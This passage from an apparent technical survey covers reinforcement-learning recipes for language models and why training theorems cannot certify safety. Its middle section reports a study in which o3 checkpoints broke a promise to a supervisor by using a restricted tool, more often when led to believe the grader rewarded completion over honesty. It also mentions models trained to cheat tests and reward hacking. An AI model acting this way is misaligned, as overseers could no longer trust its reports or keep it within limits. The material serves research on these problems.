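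Qwen's GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), introduced in 2025 and used for the Qwen3 models, replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Qwen argued that a reward for a whole response calls for a ratio of the same kind, and that ratios for single tokens add noise, especially in mixture-of-experts models. In its experiments, GSPO clipped about 15% of tokens, compared with 0.13% for GRPO, and still learned faster.

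The clipping range is tiny because $s$ is an average over tokens. *MechVQA* (2026), a study of models that read mechanical drawings, used limits of 0.0003 and 0.0004 with GSPO. An upper limit of 1.0004 on $s$ allows a 4,096-token response to become about 5 times as likely. At 131,072 tokens, the length limit for Nvidia's reasoning specialist, a response can become about $6\times10^{22}$ times as likely.

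Treating a response as a single action makes the surrogate exact only if it uses the full product of the token ratios, as explained in the discussion of trust regions. GSPO takes the root of that product, which reduces the noise but makes the surrogate inexact. Qwen's later SAPO, which the survey connects with Qwen3-VL, replaces the hard cut-off with a gradual one.

All of these limits are far looser than the improvement theorems require. DAPO's range allows a token's probability to rise from 50% to 64%, a KL divergence of at least 0.04. For a response of 131,072 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, the bound $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$ falls below 1 only if the divergence $\delta$ stays under about $1.6\times10^{-8}$ in every context.

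### Correcting for old samples

Two recipes can treat the same old sample differently. Suppose a token had probability 10% when the model generated it, 15% when the current update began and 17% now. The distillation stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra handles the two changes separately. It multiplies the token's contribution by 1.5 for the first change and clips only the second, a ratio of 1.13. GLM-5 compares the current policy directly with the rollout policy, which gives a ratio of 1.7 and would be outside DAPO's range. An advantage of GLM-5's method is that developers don't need to keep track of old versions of the policy.

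For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia discards a token in distillation if the first correction is below 0.2 or above 5. Nvidia acknowledges in its report that this masking introduces bias, and that the weights correct a token's probability but not the probability of the text before it. In the trust-region proofs, the error from this missing correction grows with length.

DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes discards whole responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the rule as a limit on the geometric mean of the token ratios, combined with a condition on the sign of the advantage. Because the rule limits only an average, it doesn't establish the condition that the improvement theorems need. *Stable Asynchrony* also reports that M2PO, another masking method, sometimes discarded nearly every token in highly asynchronous training, and that training then collapsed. Nvidia's limit of one or two updates avoids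 such extreme asynchrony.

Nvidia also reduced the mismatch between its training and inference programs directly, by reusing the choice of experts recorded during generation and calculating the last layer at higher precision. Together these changes cut the KL divergence between the programs by more than a factor of ten. This helps with any of the methods above, but it doesn't affect the mismatch caused by old weights.

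### A penalty with the wrong gradient

Where GRPO keeps the KL penalty, the usual way of estimating it contains an error that theory can identify exactly. For each sampled token, the loss in DeepSeek's original GRPO includes

$$u - 1 - \log u, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

The average of this quantity over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, and it is never negative. But training uses its gradient, and the average gradient is wrong:

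1. Differentiating the estimate gives $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.
2. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero.
3. The average of $u\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over those samples equals the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the reference model's samples.
4. What remains is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction.

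*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, cites the 2025 paper *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* for this bias.

The error changes the policy that training converges to. In the first section's example, with even reference odds and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the better response 99.995% of the time. Training with the opposite divergence converges to a policy that gives it 95.2% of the time. The gradient is also noisy. If the policy gives the worse response 0.1% of the time and the reference model gives it 50% of the time, $u$ is 500 for that response. Nearly all of the penalty's effect then comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains the worse response, which has a weight of 499.

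DeepSeek corrected the estimate in its V3.2 report by multiplying it by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before differentiating. The terms in $u$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

The average of this expression is the right gradient for the next token. In the example, the weight on the rare response falls from 499 to about 6. The correction still treats the earlier text as fixed, so it omits how a token affects the divergence later in the response. DeepSeek-V4's exact sum over the vocabulary has the same limitation.

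### Other details that agree with theory

Theorems usually assume that the samples come from a known policy. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt a response at any time, and restarting from the prompt would violate this assumption by favoring short responses, which are more likely to finish without an interruption. Suppose half of the responses have 1,000 tokens, the other half have 10,000, and every 1,000 tokens carry a 10% risk of interruption. Restarting would make 72% of the finished responses short. DeepSeek's software avoids this bias by saving each token as the model generates it and resuming from the last one saved.

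Moonshot's training loss for Kimi K1.5 and K2 in 2025 is closer to a theoretical update than PPO is. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the exact solution makes $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ equal to the reward minus $\tau\log Z$. Moonshot trained the policy to minimise the squared error in this equation, with the average reward of the sampled responses in place of $\tau\log Z$. This substitution is accurate only when the penalty is strong. For two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, while $\tau\log Z$ is 0.51 at $\tau = 10$ and 0.93 at $\tau = 0.1$.

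In an older example, Llama 3 (2024), Meta added to DPO a supervised loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2. Meta said it did this to preserve the format of responses and to stop the chosen ones from becoming less likely. Liu and colleagues' theory supports a term of this kind, but Meta cited experimental work on reasoning, so the recipe agrees with the theory but was not shaped by it.

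### What remains undisclosed

Even when a laboratory publishes its recipe, readers may have to piece it together from several reports. For the reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia refers readers to the report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which refers to an earlier one. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes masked importance sampling, while *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on a version of Ultra trained to write mathematical proofs, describes truncated importance sampling "as in Nemotron-3-Ultra". If the limit is 5, masking changes a token's weight of 8 to 0 and truncation changes it to 5, so a proof for one method would not necessarily apply to the other.

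No comparable recipe appears to be public for the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail and Anthropic published a recipe of its own, both using PPO with a KL penalty. A year later, OpenAI withheld the training method from its GPT-4 report. The 2022 recipes are not good evidence of what the companies run now, since open recipes have changed a great deal since then.

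Outsiders therefore can't find out whether these companies penalize distance from a reference model, how they estimate it, which updates they clip, how old their samples are or how they choose the final checkpoint. Access to the finished model isn't enough. Measuring its KL divergence from the reference model, for example, requires both models' probabilities for the same responses.

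## How should the gap affect claims about safety?

A theorem about an altered method can't certify a model trained with a different method. Researchers can still use the theorem to predict experimental results or find a change worth trying, and both uses require much less evidence. A safety claim becomes misleading when it presents a theorem as a certificate but the evidence supports only a prediction or an idea.

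### Certificates, predictions and ideas

| Use of a theorem | What makes the use valid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a trained model | Every condition holds in the actual training run, and the bound is small enough to exclude the harm in question | No published recipe discussed above qualifies |
| Prediction | The theory implies a result that could have turned out otherwise, and an experiment measures it | IPO's squared loss should keep probability ratios small |
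| Source of ideas | The resulting method works in experiments | PPO's clipping, a simpler substitute for TRPO's constraint |

If one condition of a certificate fails, the theorem supports no conclusion about the model, although the model may still behave well for other reasons. A theorem that includes a term for the error in a condition can still apply when that condition is not met exactly. Huang and colleagues' theorem for RLHF with a chi-squared penalty has such a term for imperfect optimisation, so a developer who could measure that error would still have a bound.

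A theory's predictions can be correct even when its assumptions are false. Agarwal and colleagues predicted from their theory that the logistic loss would allow runaway probability ratios and the squared loss would not, and their measurements matched the prediction. That finding holds whether or not the model in the experiment met every condition of the theorem.

A failed prediction doesn't refute the theorem behind it. When constrained policy optimization violated its constraints on the Safety Gym tasks, the result was evidence only against the assumption that the approximate update behaves like the exact one. Some theories predict too little for any result to contradict them. Shi and colleagues' theory, for example, allows either RLHF or DPO to perform better when the reward and policy classes are both too small.

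A theorem can be a source of ideas even if it is false. Adam's original convergence proof was wrong, yet Adam still appears to be more widely used than the repaired version. In such cases all the evidence comes from experiments, and citing the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

### One claim, link by link

Suppose a developer announces that "this model was trained with a method proved robust to overoptimization", and that the method is χPO. The theorem supports a conclusion about safety only if all of the following are true:

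- The developer ran the algorithm in the theorem.
- The theorem's assumptions held for the data and the model.
- The bound is small enough to exclude the harm in question.
- The reward in the theorem is what people want.
- The model faces the same conditions in use as in the theorem.

The algorithm is the easiest to check, because the developer can compare the training code with the paper. Most of the χPO runs in Huang and colleagues' experiment would fail this check, since they used a different function. But the code can't show whether training found the policy with the lowest loss in its class, which the theorem requires. The developer can see the loss that training reached but not the lowest possible loss.

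Some of the assumptions are easier to check than others. The developer can ensure that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. The Bradley-Terry model is partly testable, because it implies that odds multiply. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under the model they must choose A over C 88% of the time. Repeated judgements on a sample of such triples would show how far real choices depart from this. Realizability is much harder to test, because the ideal policy is unknown.

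The bound is too large even with generous figures. If rewards and implied reward gaps are at most 1, the comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of 100, $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is only 1,000, and the unspecified constant is 1, then guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 takes about 550 million comparisons. With the 92,900 comparisons in the paper's experiment, the bound is 7.7, even though the shortfall can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 might not be reassuring either, because one response in ten could still earn 0 where the comparison policy earned 1. Limits on average cost have the same weakness.

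The "true" reward in the theorem is whatever explains the labellers' choices. If labellers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, even a method robust to overoptimization will learn that preference.

Averaging several reward models can reduce their independent errors but not the errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on the average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the ideal reward, provided that the models' errors are unbiased. Suppose each model typically misjudges a response by 0.5, independently of the others. Averaging 16 of them reduces the typical error to 0.125. At $\beta = 0.1$, an overrated response then has about 3.5 times its proper weight in the best policy, compared with 148 times for a single model. But if all the models share an error of 0.3, the weight stays at about 20 times its proper value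 however many models the developer adds. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share the labellers' mistakes.

The last condition concerns how the model is used. The theorem bounds an average over the training prompts, so it doesn't cover cases after release where people send other prompts, attach tools or deliberately attack the model.

The developer could make the announcement accurate by saying that it used a variant of χPO, and that a similar variant deteriorated less than DPO during long training in a summarization experiment with a one-billion-parameter model. This claim is weaker, but readers can check it, and it is true whether or not the theorem applies.

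### High reward for the wrong reasons

Even if the reward were exactly what people want, a guarantee of high reward on the training prompts wouldn't cover how a policy behaves elsewhere. Two policies that give the same responses to the training prompts have the same expected reward on them, whatever produces those responses. A bound on that reward can't distinguish the two policies, though they may behave very differently on other prompts.

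Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research measured one such difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the process that scores the model's outputs.

The method changes a model's beliefs about what its grader and users prefer, then checks whether its behavior changes. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style, and the other learns the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader rewards, and the size of the difference between the copies measures reward-seeking. Teaching only the grader's preference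 would make the results harder to interpret, because the model might infer that users share it. Stating the preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, since capable models may suspect a test.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one evaluation, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

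| Checkpoint | Documents state that the grader rewards completing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. Training could therefore bring measured dishonesty within a limit and still produce a model that lies when it believes nobody is grading honesty.

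The individual rates are harder to interpret than the gap. After either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than it had at the start, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty in general. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards task completion as it had before seeing any documents.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. The average gap was 33 points for an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. They then trained three versions, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided most strongly with the authority it had learned to please.

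*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model might notice that it could pass a coding test by hard-coding the expected answers, decide that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its response is what the developers wanted. Theorems about overoptimization concern the gap between learned and true reward, and there is no such gap in this example.

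Such a model is also hard to correct, because if it predicts the grader's preferences accurately, it earns full reward and training has nothing to penalize. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that penalizing misbehavior may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. It also cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though this doesn't establish that the model acts on that awareness.

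Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result as a course project, using published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but did not find the effect. The two studies used different models and training, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Even in o3, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

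### Predicting which behaviors will spread

Mathematics may be more useful here for forecasting than for certification. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, from the model that supervised fine-tuning produces, which behaviors reinforcement learning will make more common. Suppose a share $p$ of responses shows some behavior, and the average advantage of those responses is $g$ higher than that of the rest. Under GRPO, the log-odds of the behavior change with each batch by about

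$$2\,\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant for the training recipe. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears because training can reinforce a behavior only when the model produces it, and only in contrast to responses without it.

The time a behavior takes to reach 50% therefore depends heavily on its starting frequency. If $g$ stays the same, then compared with a behavior that starts at 10%, one that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long.

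The report compares predicted with realised gains across 318 training runs. A behavior's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted the outcome better than frequency alone, and changes to the reward function accurately predicted the suppression of misbehavior. These comparisons could have shown the forecasts to be wrong, and most convergence theorems are never tested that way. The formula is still an approximation, and forecasting a whole run requires an assumption about how $g$ will change as the model improves.

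A behavior can also spread when the reward function doesn't measure it. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in half of its responses, and these are correct 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If the reward depends only on correctness, these responses still have an average advantage 0.4 higher than the rest, so reasoning about the grader becomes more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology that relates changes in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, advantage takes the place of reproductive success. The researchers simulated a policy stored as a table, with a trait that was correlated with the quality of an action but had no effect on its reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was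 negative, and the equation closely reproduced these changes. A trait that appeared in no response could not change. The equation needs the covariance at each step, so by itself it is better for explaining a run than for forecasting one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified it on several training pipelines and models. They hope these measurements will give researchers a shared way to compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

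A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose training makes 10,000 updates. If they all happen in one environment, a skill specific to it can benefit from all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each environment's specific skill benefits from only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from all 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly between environments and that specific skills don't transfer at all, but a skill such as arithmetic is useful in many environments. It also assumes that every response uses either the strategy or a skill, but a model can reason about its grader and still need the skill to solve the problem. Real training could therefore favor reward-seeking much less than the calculation suggests, or not at all.

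Such a prediction is about a tendency. It can help developers decide which checkpoints to examine and which training environments to change, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model seeks reward. To explain the Olmo 3 result with these quantities, researchers could measure how often the model reasoned about graders before reinforcement learning, and whether doing so earned it extra reward.

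### Decoration or insight

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) use "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses readers without making anything clearer. They object to theorems that lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. Their examples include some of Steinhardt's own earlier work and the convergence theorem for Adam. That theorem covered convex problems, but the paper was about an optimiser for neural networks, whose training is generally not convex.

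One way to judge whether a theory adds insight or is only there for show is to ask whether it changed the experiment. χPO's theory passes this test, because the proof identified large probability ratios as the problem and penalizing them helped in the experiment. The bound in *Trust Region Masking* does worse, because it doesn't separate the thresholds that worked from those that failed.

Many theorists would reply that simplified settings are how a field finds out what matters. Gan and colleagues call theory and engineering equally indispensable, and point out that about 33 years separated the universal approximation theorem from ChatGPT. The theorem showed that neural networks can closely approximate any continuous function, which gave people a reason to take networks seriously. But it didn't show that training would find the right network, so the example supports theory as a source of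 ideas, not as a way to certify a model.

Theorists sometimes state the limits of their own results. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy's shortfall on new prompts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. They warn in their impact statement that the theorem assumes linear rewards, and that applying it in safety-critical areas without allowing for a wrong model "could lead to an underestimation of alignment errors".

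The warning is apt, and it applies to other parts of the analysis too. The algorithm receives the true reward of every response, so the theorem doesn't cover errors in a learned reward model. The paper also assumes that the features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, so a model with 4,096 features can have at most 4,096 possible responses to each prompt. With stochastic gradient training, the bound has an extra term proportional to $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ steps, so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps. Matching the $1/\sqrt n$ rate with 10,000 prompts takes about $10^{16}$ steps, whereas Nvidia branched off its specialist models after 120 steps. Finally, the guarantee applies to the step with the smallest gradient over the full dataset, which Li and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation to identify and is not the one developers usually keep.

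The abstract nevertheless describes the framework as "consistent with practice" and the results as new evidence for why RLHF generalises. The framework does come closer to practice than analyses that stop at the reward model, because it follows the policy through training. But someone who read only the abstract could get a much stronger impression of the results than the impact statement supports.

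### Guarantees for the finished system

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a different kind of guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification in the modelled world. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm.

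This approach avoids much of the gap between theorem and training. The verifier examines the finished system, so it doesn't matter whether the developer ran χPO exactly or whether the data had good coverage. The specification still has to capture what people want, and the world model has to capture the conditions of use.

Critics doubt that anyone can build either component well enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof provides strong guarantees only about symbols. Extending them to the physical world would require an accurate model of very complex systems, such as human bodies, and precise measurements of their starting state. The objection is strongest for open-ended uses, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice, and weaker where the relevant part of the world is small and well understood, as with a controller that must keep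 a temperature within a range.

A safety case is a less ambitious approach. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for advanced AI: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A theorem about training could support only the argument that the system is trustworthy. Arguments from inability or control are meant to hold even if training went wrong.

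A safety case suits theorems about altered methods because each assumption becomes a separate claim that needs its own evidence. In a safety case for the χPO model, training records could support the claim about where the responses came from, but the claim that the bound is small would fail. The word "proved" in the earlier announcement hides that failure, but anyone reading the safety case could see it and know that the argument rests on experiments.

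### What a computer-checked proof settles

Computer-checked proofs remove one source of doubt, which is whether the proof is correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is an excellent task for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get through.

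Checking proofs by machine would help the literature on alignment training. A proof checker would have rejected the original convergence proof for Adam and the later flawed proof for AMSGrad. It would also force authors to state every assumption, including those that a written proof leaves implicit.

But a proof checker can't determine whether the theorem is about the right thing. A checked version of the theorem by Li, Yi and colleagues would still be about linear rewards that someone already knows. The difficult part becomes specifying what to prove. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every response containing one of 500 listed phrases, but proving that it blocks every dangerous response would require an exact definition of "dangerous".

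Software is easier to specify. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These proofs don't cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs, and they don't rule out wrong answers. Because the scope is explicit, a user can tell whether a program falls within it.

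The same approach could strengthen the first link in the chain by proving that a training program computes the update in a theorem. This would be much harder than the RISC-V example, since large training runs divide the work among many processors and use rounded arithmetic. Such a proof also wouldn't remove errors that come from the data. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses, a fully verified program for fitting the reward would still lead to the wrong response 27% of the time.
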